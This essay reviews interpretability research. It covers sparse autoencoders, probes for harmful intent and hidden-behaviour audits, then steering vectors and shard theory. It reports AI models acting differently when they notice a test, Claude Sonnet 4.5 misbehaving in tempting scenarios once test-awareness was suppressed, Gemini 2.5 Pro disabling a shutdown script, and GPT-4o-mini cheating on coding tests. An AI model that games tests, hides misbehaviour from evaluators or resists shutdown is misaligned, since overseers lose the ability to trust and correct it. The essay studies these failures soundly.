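Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made many other problems far easier. According to a comment on a 2024 LessWrong post, some researchers at Anthropic hoped, more specifically, to list a model's features and use the list to test for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. If one feature stood for deceiving the user, developers could watch for it.

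The agenda's central claim is therefore that an SAE's features match the model's own concepts closely and completely enough for people to rely on them. Completeness matters because a list of features that left out deception would make a deceptive model look safe.

Nobody has a true list of a model's concepts to check an SAE's features against, so researchers measured how accurately the SAE rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of active features. They counted a new design as progress if it improved this trade-off. A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on such work and found several designs that improved it. The team later wrote that it was unclear what a lower but still substantial error meant, and that in the first six months it had not learned much either way about its original question.

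Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can score well on reconstruction while missing most of the underlying features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about twenty features from a list of 3,200, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. A feature for deception might well be rare in a model that seldom deceives anyone, and rare features are the kind the SAEs missed.

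The researchers also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some parts of the SAEs at, or close to, random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to what the model outputs. One of the restrictions still left the SAE room to learn a fair amount. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with something perpendicular to that starting point. The experiment shows that good scores on these tests aren't enough to establish that an SAE works, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

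### Casper's predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had complained about missing comparisons well before this. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper appeared later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Casper scored the predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024).

Casper had given a 99% chance to experiments in which people judge by eye whether features make sense, 95% to edits of the model's behaviour on conveniently chosen examples, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task. The paper had all three. The other seven results he considered were harder, such as removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as existing methods, or finding and fixing a bug that nobody knew about. He had given each of these a chance of between 5% and 25%, and judged that the paper achieved none of them.

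Under his scoring rule, the paper gained 1 − *p* for each thing it did and lost *p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was his predicted probability. The total was −0.74, which sounds worse than it is. It is the difference between the three successes that happened and the 3.74 he expected, which is the sum of his probabilities. He also gave every success a probability above 50% and every failure a probability below it. The split between the three successes and the seven failures is more informative than the total, because the successes were demonstrations and most of the failures would have required the method to compete with something else.

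Casper accused Anthropic of overselling the work and wondered whether it was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research. He pointed out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that interpretability was solved. Commenters replied that the firm was to blame, since Anthropic's researchers had openly described how much remained to be done. Casper called these points basically fair, but thought researchers should write in a way that makes such misuse harder. Another commenter defended the paper, saying that somebody had to find out whether SAEs work on large models and that outside researchers couldn't run that experiment.

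One commenter asked whether the paper's steering examples, in which researchers changed the model's behaviour by turning features up or down, counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had not decided in advance which changes they wanted, and had not compared SAEs with the many other ways to change a model's behaviour.

The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* covered work across the whole field over another year, and resolved to "no" in June 2025. Eight out of ten was a high bar, so several of the harder items could still have happened.

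### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the kind of comparison Casper had asked for. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already enable something that other methods could not easily do. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent, which is when a user asks a chat model for something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

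For training, they took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They combined some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to get a request past a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only for a harmful text's word count. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent reframings that were not in the training data, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

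The baseline was a dense linear probe, meaning one that uses every number in the activations, trained on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized chat model. The SAE probes could use only one or a few features. Smith and colleagues didn't expect the SAE probes to beat the baseline on familiar prompts, but thought they might out of distribution. A dense probe can pick up accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the important ones.

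Each score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse; could not fit the training set | Worse, though close in some cases after fine-tuning |
| About twenty SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
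| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower, or 0.039 after fine-tuning |

The SAE probes learned the familiar prompts well enough but transferred worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The last row suggests they transferred worse partly because the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

The researchers suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text instead of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well as fine-tuning.

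The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs because the dense probe benefited from a discovery made with one. While inspecting an early version of the data, the team noticed that one of the best SAE features for recognising harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers cleaned up this and other accidental differences before the final test. They said they might never have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read the data by hand, but added that other researchers had found such patterns by simpler means.

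This result is fairly strong evidence that these SAEs were a poor way to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence about the central claim that SAE features match a model's concepts. Smith and colleagues said that in hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect list of concepts would not produce a good probe that uses only a few of them. Alternatively, the model may have the relevant concepts and the SAEs may have learned them badly. The baseline's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for SAEs to do better, so the test was much more likely to count against them than for them. The team would still have found a close second place encouraging if the SAE probe had worked in a usefully different way.

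### Early gains and stronger baselines

A single task might just be one that SAEs do badly on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the Google DeepMind researchers also worked on this paper, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

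The researchers looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to have an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half of the training examples, and tested some probes on a different kind of data, such as text in another language. On average, SAE probes did not improve on the baselines in any of these conditions.

Their main comparison imitated someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved the final test score. When data was plentiful and balanced, the SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Without this procedure, a researcher could train many SAE probes, report whichever scored highest on the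 test set, and make SAEs look better than the baselines by luck.

SAEs looked promising at first for a few jobs, including finding faults in datasets and detecting properties spread over many words. In each case, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results once they improved the baseline. For example, SAE probes sometimes did better than ordinary probes that read only the last token, because the SAE probes could collect evidence from the whole text, but they had no consistent advantage over a probe that learned which tokens to attend to. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, also because they collected evidence from the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues guessed that a probe that learned which tokens to attend to would have done well there too.

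Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening, but said it was not enough by itself to make them change direction. They gave SAEs a lower priority for two further reasons. Other groups had also reported poor results, both in removing dangerous knowledge from models and in steering models on a benchmark called AxBench. Clear wins over good baselines were also rare, and mostly on contrived tasks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, a task close to the original hope for SAEs. The Google DeepMind team stressed that it did not consider SAEs useless, but thought they were unlikely to transform the field.

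### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay opens with a success at Anthropic. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never misbehaved on some of its alignment tests, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness (a direction in the activations that changes the model's behaviour), the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

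Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, describes the main test, a set of 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers tried fourteen vectors, of which ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and four came from contrast pairs, which need no SAE. For one of these four, they ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", then subtracted one set of activations from the other. Suppressing any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, at rates mostly between 1% and 5% and at most 8–9%,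 while the rest left the rate at 0%. Ten randomly chosen SAE features of the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour wasn't a response to just any disturbance of the model.

The 8% figure is the highest of fourteen results and comes from only 100 scenarios. On a test about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases out of 50, and on one about financial crimes it stayed at zero. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained part of the improvement but not all of it. Google DeepMind's claim that the tests had been measuring awareness instead of alignment goes further than this evidence supports. Anthropic also could not rule out that the vectors represented something related to ethics as well as testing, or that steering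 had in some cases made the model reason less well.

#### Who gets the credit

Reverse-engineering, which aims to work out a network's algorithms in detail, has the weakest claim to credit. Anthropic said it did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect, and Google DeepMind described the key result as an application of working with model internals rather than a gain in understanding.

SAEs have a better claim to credit, at least for the discovery. Anthropic trained one on a snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on the misalignment tests, and nobody had to specify them in advance. But Anthropic said it also investigated because the model's outputs more and more often included statements that it was in a test. The team could have noticed this by reading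 transcripts, so it would probably have investigated without the SAE.

Google DeepMind says that the best steering vector came from a single contrast pair. Its researchers add that a year earlier they would have predicted that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier. The system card's comparison of the two kinds of vector is looser than this suggests, because Anthropic gave all the SAE vectors the same length but did not match the contrast vectors to them. Some of the difference may therefore come from how strongly each vector steered the model. In a second experiment, in which another AI audited the model over long conversations, an SAE feature ("fake or suspicious content") and a contrast vector (fictional against real) both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Even a draw is a poor result for SAEs, because a contrast vector needs only two sentences and a subtraction, whereas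 an SAE needs a large training run and someone to search through its features.

The finding may not generalise. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, steering again made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehaviour. Tim Hua, who had worked on similar steering experiments, discussed this result in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. One difference is that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios much like those in the test. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on noticing a test as a reminder to behave well. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

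### The turn to proxy tasks

Google DeepMind used the Sonnet 4.5 case to explain a change of direction. Its team no longer had fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. It now wanted each project to have a "North Star" (an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe) and a proxy task measurable on today's models. In the Sonnet case, the North Star was to stop models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress such behaviour in one current model.

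The team proposed checking a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had got closer to the North Star. This is much the same as the first section's standard for vindication. Reconstruction error failed the check because nobody could say what a given improvement would allow people to do. Detecting harmful intent did better because the team had made a falsifiable prediction about it, which turned out to be wrong.

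Google DeepMind also advised researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

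People may learn to do well on the proxy without making progress on the goal. Google DeepMind's team raised this problem itself, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of these admissions but fail on a model that lies strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways in which success on the proxy could fail to bring progress on the goal, and to replace the proxy when this happens. Someone has to notice the failure first, which is hardest when the goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet. The team also accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to bigger breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do.

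SAE researchers have already described how measures can go wrong. Smith and colleagues imagined an SAE in which a few uninterpretable features reconstruct the activations entirely, while very many others each detect a particular pair of words. This SAE would explain almost nothing, even though its average feature would be very easy to interpret.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found problems in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He examined six measures, two of which test whether removing certain features affects only the intended concept. Scores on those two could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one. Other measures were too noisy for the small comparisons that researchers usually make. Chanin trained four slightly different designs three times each, with different random starting points,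 and on several measures a different design scored best each time, so an improvement found in a single run would be mostly luck.

The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, while the older version of the same test used only five. SAE researchers therefore got their best way of checking for progress from a study that found SAEs fell short, though even this measure could not reliably distinguish close variants of one design.

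### Exploration and auditing

In every probing failure, the researchers had already chosen the concept and had labelled examples of it. A linear probe uses those labels directly, so it is a very strong competitor. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this explains the mixed record. In their view, SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are powerful for finding ones that nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion, crediting SAEs and closely related tools with showing, for instance, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they plan ahead without saying so.

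This division of labour is plausible, and the question-mark feature fits it well, but it changes the claim. A tool for suggesting hypotheses can be useful even if it misses most of a model's concepts, because people can test its suggestions by other means. To certify that a model isn't deceptive, however, a tool must not miss the important concept. Successes in exploration therefore show that SAEs are useful but do little to support the original hope.

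Several of these uses concern data more than models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes running a collection of texts through a model and using the SAE features as labels, so that people can search and compare the texts by concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) has some of the best results against baselines. It used SAE features to match mathematical statements written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, with their counterparts in other proof languages. The features beat the model's ordinary dense vectors by 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30 on three languages, and beat a comparison of the text itself by 0.15 to 0.17. On seven ordinary programming languages, SAE features were roughly level with dense vectors in most cases and clearly worse on C++, and comparing the text worked better on all seven. The result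 on proof languages is a real improvement, but few people had this task in mind when they started building SAEs, and it has little to do with deception.

Anthropic has kept working on the method. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and describes a new variant that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

Auditing is the kind of exploration closest to the original hope, because an auditor looks for a problem without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time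 and measured how its success rate changed.

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised success to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A second AI wrote many varied openings for a text, the target model continued them, and the investigator received the results. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on the easier models, but the strongest of these were activation oracles and one form of steering, not SAEs.

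The researchers also found that a tool could produce good clues without helping the investigator, which sometimes ignored them or couldn't tell them from noise. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the SAE tool showed it features from only 50 generic prompts. A more capable auditor who could choose the prompts might get more out of the same SAE. But the same investigator used the other tools too, and Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models before the main test. Even the best black-box tools lost most of their advantage over ordinary chat on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

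## Shard theory and steering vectors

Subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another produced one of the steering vectors that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alex Turner popularised this technique in 2023, shortly after he and Quintin Pope developed the shard theory agenda, and he credits shard theory with leading him to it. Steering vectors have since become a small field of research. But shard theory is about how AI systems acquire values, and a good way of editing a model's behaviour may tell us very little about that.

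### Several values instead of one goal

In Pope and Turner's account, reinforcement learning produces many separate influences on decisions, which they call shards, each active only in certain situations. Many older arguments about AI risk instead assume that an advanced AI will pursue one fixed goal, and focus on what that goal will be. Pope and Turner thought that neither people nor trained networks work that way.

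CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, uses friendship as an example of how a shard forms. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the joke-teller's reward centre activates. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. Over time this creates a friendship shard, which affects decisions in similar situations. Turner thinks this is why people probably care more about those they can see, since they were usually with others when the learning happened.

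The theory makes three claims that matter for safety:

- A trained agent has several values, and its situation determines which of them are active.
- Researchers can predict the values, and when they will be active, from the agent's history of rewards.
- An AI does not need perfect values, because even a partial set of shards that favour human welfare will carry weight in its decisions.

The claim about prediction is central, because developers can't deliberately give an AI good shards unless they know what their training will produce. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), likewise describes the programme's aim as explaining how reinforcement schedules relate to learned values. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Pope went further and argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one. Pope compared this to copying a painting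 by hand. A camera reproduces the colours more exactly, but a painter may also reproduce the texture or smell of the paint, which the photographer didn't know mattered.

Shard theory put some existing ideas in new terms. Researchers had already described goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent does well in training but learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. A reviewer on LessWrong thought that most of shard theory's claims were at least roughly true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Its more distinctive ideas were that agents would keep several values instead of settling on one goal, that the order of their experiences would strongly affect which values they developed, and that developers could learn to predict those values.

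Critics asked what happens when an agent becomes capable enough to reconcile its shards. Turner replied that he had "burned out" before getting past the introductory material. In 2024 he still considered the theory broadly correct, but wished he had called it a "frame" and set out its claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticise.

### The maze and the cheese vector

Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieved little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, so that when they asked how he had done it, he could answer, "well, thanks to shard theory". This is good advice for getting attention, but it is a weak test of shard theory, because a false theory can also help people find a useful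 technique.

Turner's team, part of the MATS training programme for alignment researchers, studied a network that other people had trained to move a mouse through mazes. During training, the mouse started in the bottom left and earned a reward for reaching cheese, which was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The training therefore rewarded going to the cheese and going to the top right equally. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

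To find out whether the two tendencies were separate inside the network, the team ran it on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without cheese, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations while the network was running, the mouse tended to ignore the cheese. They also found a channel in the middle of the network where changing a single activation often sent the mouse to a place they chose.

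Turner wrote in a comment that the team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them". He also wrote that he "would not have tried this project or its interventions" without shard theory. This is good evidence that shard theory inspired the work, since he is in the best position to know. He added, "I haven't yet done deep credit assignment on this question", and expected a more careful assessment to depend on the predictions he had registered in advance.

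### Predictions without a published score

Each team member had recorded predictions during the project. On 1 March 2023, before publishing the results, Turner invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under the name TurnTrout. He promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, and to post the team's answers later in a retrospective.

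The readers' answers help show how surprising the main result was. One question was whether the team would conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for reaching the cheese and one for reaching the corner. Readers who gave a number put the probability between 60% and 85%. Suppose an observer gave shard theory a 30% chance of being true and this result a 70% chance of happening. Even if the theory guaranteed the result, seeing it would raise the theory's probability only to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%. If the theory only made the result likely, the increase would be smaller.

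A harder question was whether the agent had a single goal, several goals that depended on context, or something weirder. Readers put the probability of several goals anywhere from 15% to 60%. One put 99% on something weirder and said the answer for several goals depended on the definition. An unambiguous result on this question would have been more informative, but the team would have had to define what counted as a goal.

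The mouse seemed slightly more likely to take cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team allowed for the number of steps through the maze. An ideal planner would consider only the steps, so this was a small hint that the mouse was not one. However, the team called its statistics non-rigorous and had low confidence in the finding.

One reader suggested that the team should also record what it would expect if particular assumptions were false. Otherwise, its members could explain away a wrong prediction and keep their favorite assumptions, as Lakatos's astronomer did with the cloud of dust.

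The promised scoring of the predictions does not seem to have appeared. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page, last edited in January 2026, lists the request for predictions and several write-ups of the maze experiments, but no retrospective on the forecasts. One of the listed posts, *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), used the same network to investigate whether shards depend on context, which suggests that the original experiments had not settled the question.

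MATS's *Team Shard* page, which recruits researchers for winter 2027, lists steering vectors first among the group's new methods. According to the page, shard theory has "helped unlock" them and other empirical insights. Turner's testimony supports this if it means that the theory inspired the work. But the page also invites applicants to put the theory on a firmer mathematical footing, and they could easily assume that the listed successes are evidence for it.

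### The arithmetic on a language model

Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes when he wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. In May 2023 his team published a version for GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations *h* at one layer. They then computed a steering vector *v* and added it, multiplied by a chosen strength *c*, while the model was processing a new prompt:

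*v* = *h*("Love") − *h*("Hate")

*h*(new prompt, steered) = *h*(new prompt) + *c* × *v*

Suppose the layer had only three activations, with values of (2, 1, 0) for "Love" and (−1, 1, 1) for "Hate". The steering vector would be (3, 0, −1). If the new prompt produced (1, 4, 2), steering with a strength of 2 would change this to (7, 4, 0). The middle number stays the same because it didn't differ between the two prompts. A negative strength would push the model the other way, which is how the team made the network act as if the cheese weren't there.

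The method changed the sentiment and topic of the model's text. It needed no training and only one pair of prompts, so researchers could try a new vector in seconds. This was a practical advance, and Turner seems to have been right to pursue it early.

But the rough check from the first section goes against shard theory, because removing the word "shard" would not change the calculation. GPT-2-XL had also learned by predicting internet text rather than by earning rewards, so it had no reward history from which to forecast its values. Steering it therefore could not test the theory's central claim.

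### Other routes to the same method

Other researchers had already steered GPT-2 without shard theory. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters) introduced the term "steering vectors" in May 2022, two months before the first of Turner's best-known shard posts. The researchers added vectors to the activations of a small version of GPT-2. They started each vector at random and adjusted it, while keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model produced a chosen sentence. When they added the vectors in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly.

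They then tried to change the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting vectors. They subtracted the average vector for 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews from the average for 100 negative ones. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced "the taste is unpleasant." When they added one and a half times the difference, the model got stuck repeating that the taste was bitter. The method changed sentiment about as well as some models built for the task.

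Subramani and colleagues had to optimise a separate vector for every sentence, whereas Turner's team only had to read the activations from two prompts. It is fair to credit Turner's team with that simplification, but the idea of subtracting one set of vectors from another and adding the result is much older. Turner's own history of the method goes back to arithmetic on word vectors in 2013 and, in 2016, a "smile vector" that made generated faces smile.

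Around the same time as the GPT-2-XL work, Li and colleagues (2023) developed inference-time intervention to make language models more truthful. They used linear probes to find the parts of a model most relevant to truth, then added a "truth vector" to those parts. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published a broader programme called representation engineering. Their method applies PCA to the differences between pairs of activations.

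Shard theory probably had little effect on whether steering vectors were invented, but it may have led alignment researchers to adopt them sooner, since the maze and GPT-2-XL posts were widely read and Turner promoted the method energetically. Turner credits Subramani and colleagues with the term, but he has written both that he popularised steering vectors and that he "came up with" them. The second claim is more accurate for his team's simpler version than for the general idea.

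### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the obvious alternative of asking the model to write about a concept, such as baseball. It tested two of Google's small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer tested, it used each method to work 500 concepts, one at a time, into answers to ordinary instructions.

Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

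3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0. This matters because a strong steering vector can easily make a model mention baseball while ruining the rest of the answer.

The method closest to Turner's was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on 72 texts without the concept from the average on 72 texts with it. The researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. The table gives the average over two layers of each model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1 is a trained steering method that the researchers introduced themselves.

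| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Prompting did much better than difference in means, and its lead grew on the larger model because that model was better at following instructions. Difference in means did no better on the larger model. It was much stronger at detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.942 compared with 0.929 for asking a language model (0.5 is guessing). A direction can therefore be very good for detecting a concept without being good for producing it.

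The gap between ReFT-r1 and difference in means suggests that better ways of finding a vector could help a lot. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found something similar for sparse autoencoders. They matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The features then scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. Their test was easier than the original in one respect, because they kept only the best matches and filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well.

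Prompting is the right baseline for most practical purposes because developers can use it without extra work, though Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that it can seem unfair, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. The case for steering is stronger when a prompt would defeat the purpose. In the Sonnet 4.5 tests, for example, telling the model that it wasn't in a test might have made it more suspicious.

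#### Turner's test on Gemini

Turner himself encountered a stronger baseline. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja tried to use steering to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. They trained a vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA to make the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. A simpler method, subtracting two prompts, had worked well on Gemini 1.0 but, on early evidence, not on Gemini 1.5. They compared the trained vector with LoRA fine-tuning and with putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt.

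| Method | Gain on the first version of Gemini 1.5 | Gain on the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 16 points | 17.6 points |
| Examples in the prompt | 4 points | 20 points |
| LoRA | 17.8 points | At least 20 points |

The steering vector produced a slightly larger gain on the second version of the model than on the first, but it lost its advantage over prompting because the second version was much better at learning from examples in the prompt. If Turner and Kurzeja had stopped after the first version, they could have published an impressive steering result that was partly due to that version's weakness at learning from examples.

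They also found that someone had accidentally reversed the correct answers in a second test, where the vector had seemed to raise accuracy on one part from 25% to 56%. They decided that the multiple-choice versions of both tests measured truthfulness poorly, so the vector might only have taught the model to spot patterns in the questions. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred steering to a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model) changed its mind after the update.

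In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja published the result and called it "largely negative". Turner wrote that Ryan Greenblatt's scepticism had predicted the outcome better than his own view, and that the most painful part was losing a bet. The maze predictions were never scored in this way. The result counts against steering as a general way to improve benchmark scores. Like the success on GPT-2-XL, and for the same reason, it provides almost no evidence about shard theory.

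### The reward hacker trained on honest answers

A later experiment is closer to what shard theory is about. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

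The researchers then threw away every answer that cheated. They trained the model on the remaining 146 honest answers, but removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before. When they left the encouragement in the training prompt, the model cheated less.

The reasoning the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. In half of these passages the model mentioned the tests, and in about a third it said it intended to pass them, even though every final answer was honest. The same training data made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after the training. But all the models cheated more than they did when the encouragement was left in the training prompt.

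Turner had mentored the project and suggested its original idea, that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour. He called the result "a win for the frame" that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, a view he and Pope had argued for since 2022. He thought most people had previously seen reinforcement learning as a sieve that lets only good behaviour through. He gave himself and Pope "a bunch of points", but admitted that his prediction had been less precise than the result.

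Oliver Daniels objected that people had widely discussed, before 2022, models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. One reply was that a model can earn high reward without trying to maximise it, and that people should stop confusing the two. Another was that the model in this experiment had picked up a habit that did nothing to earn reward.

#### What policy gradients predict

Another commenter thought that the result followed from how policy gradient methods work. These are a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, which includes PPO. When a model writes some reasoning and then an answer, and earns a reward *R*, the basic method changes the model's weights in proportion to

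*R* × ∇[log P(reasoning given prompt) + log P(answer given prompt and reasoning)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would increase the bracketed quantity fastest. The reward multiplies both terms, so rewarding a good answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely, whether or not the reasoning helped. Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but keeping only the honest examples has much the same effect as giving them a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0.

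The formula does not determine which effect will be stronger on a new problem. Training made the model more likely to reason about the tests, but also more likely to answer honestly after such reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues were not very surprised that their method encouraged cheating, but were surprised that this outweighed the effect of training only on honest answers. One commenter guessed that the model already tended to make its answers consistent with its reasoning, so reasoning more like a cheat led it to cheat more.

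The commenter who brought up policy gradients concluded that the good parts of shard theory mostly explained policy gradient methods to AI safety researchers, "but it needed explaining, so they deserve credit for doing it". Someone who replied doubted that the researchers had needed the explanation, but agreed that they had neglected the possibility of shaping a model's goals through careful use of reward. Another commenter argued that most of the credit should go to whoever thinks of an informative experiment, even if many people could have predicted the result once they heard the design. That is a good argument for crediting shard theory with inspiring the experiment, but the result isn't strong evidence for the theory, since many people with other views would have expected it too.

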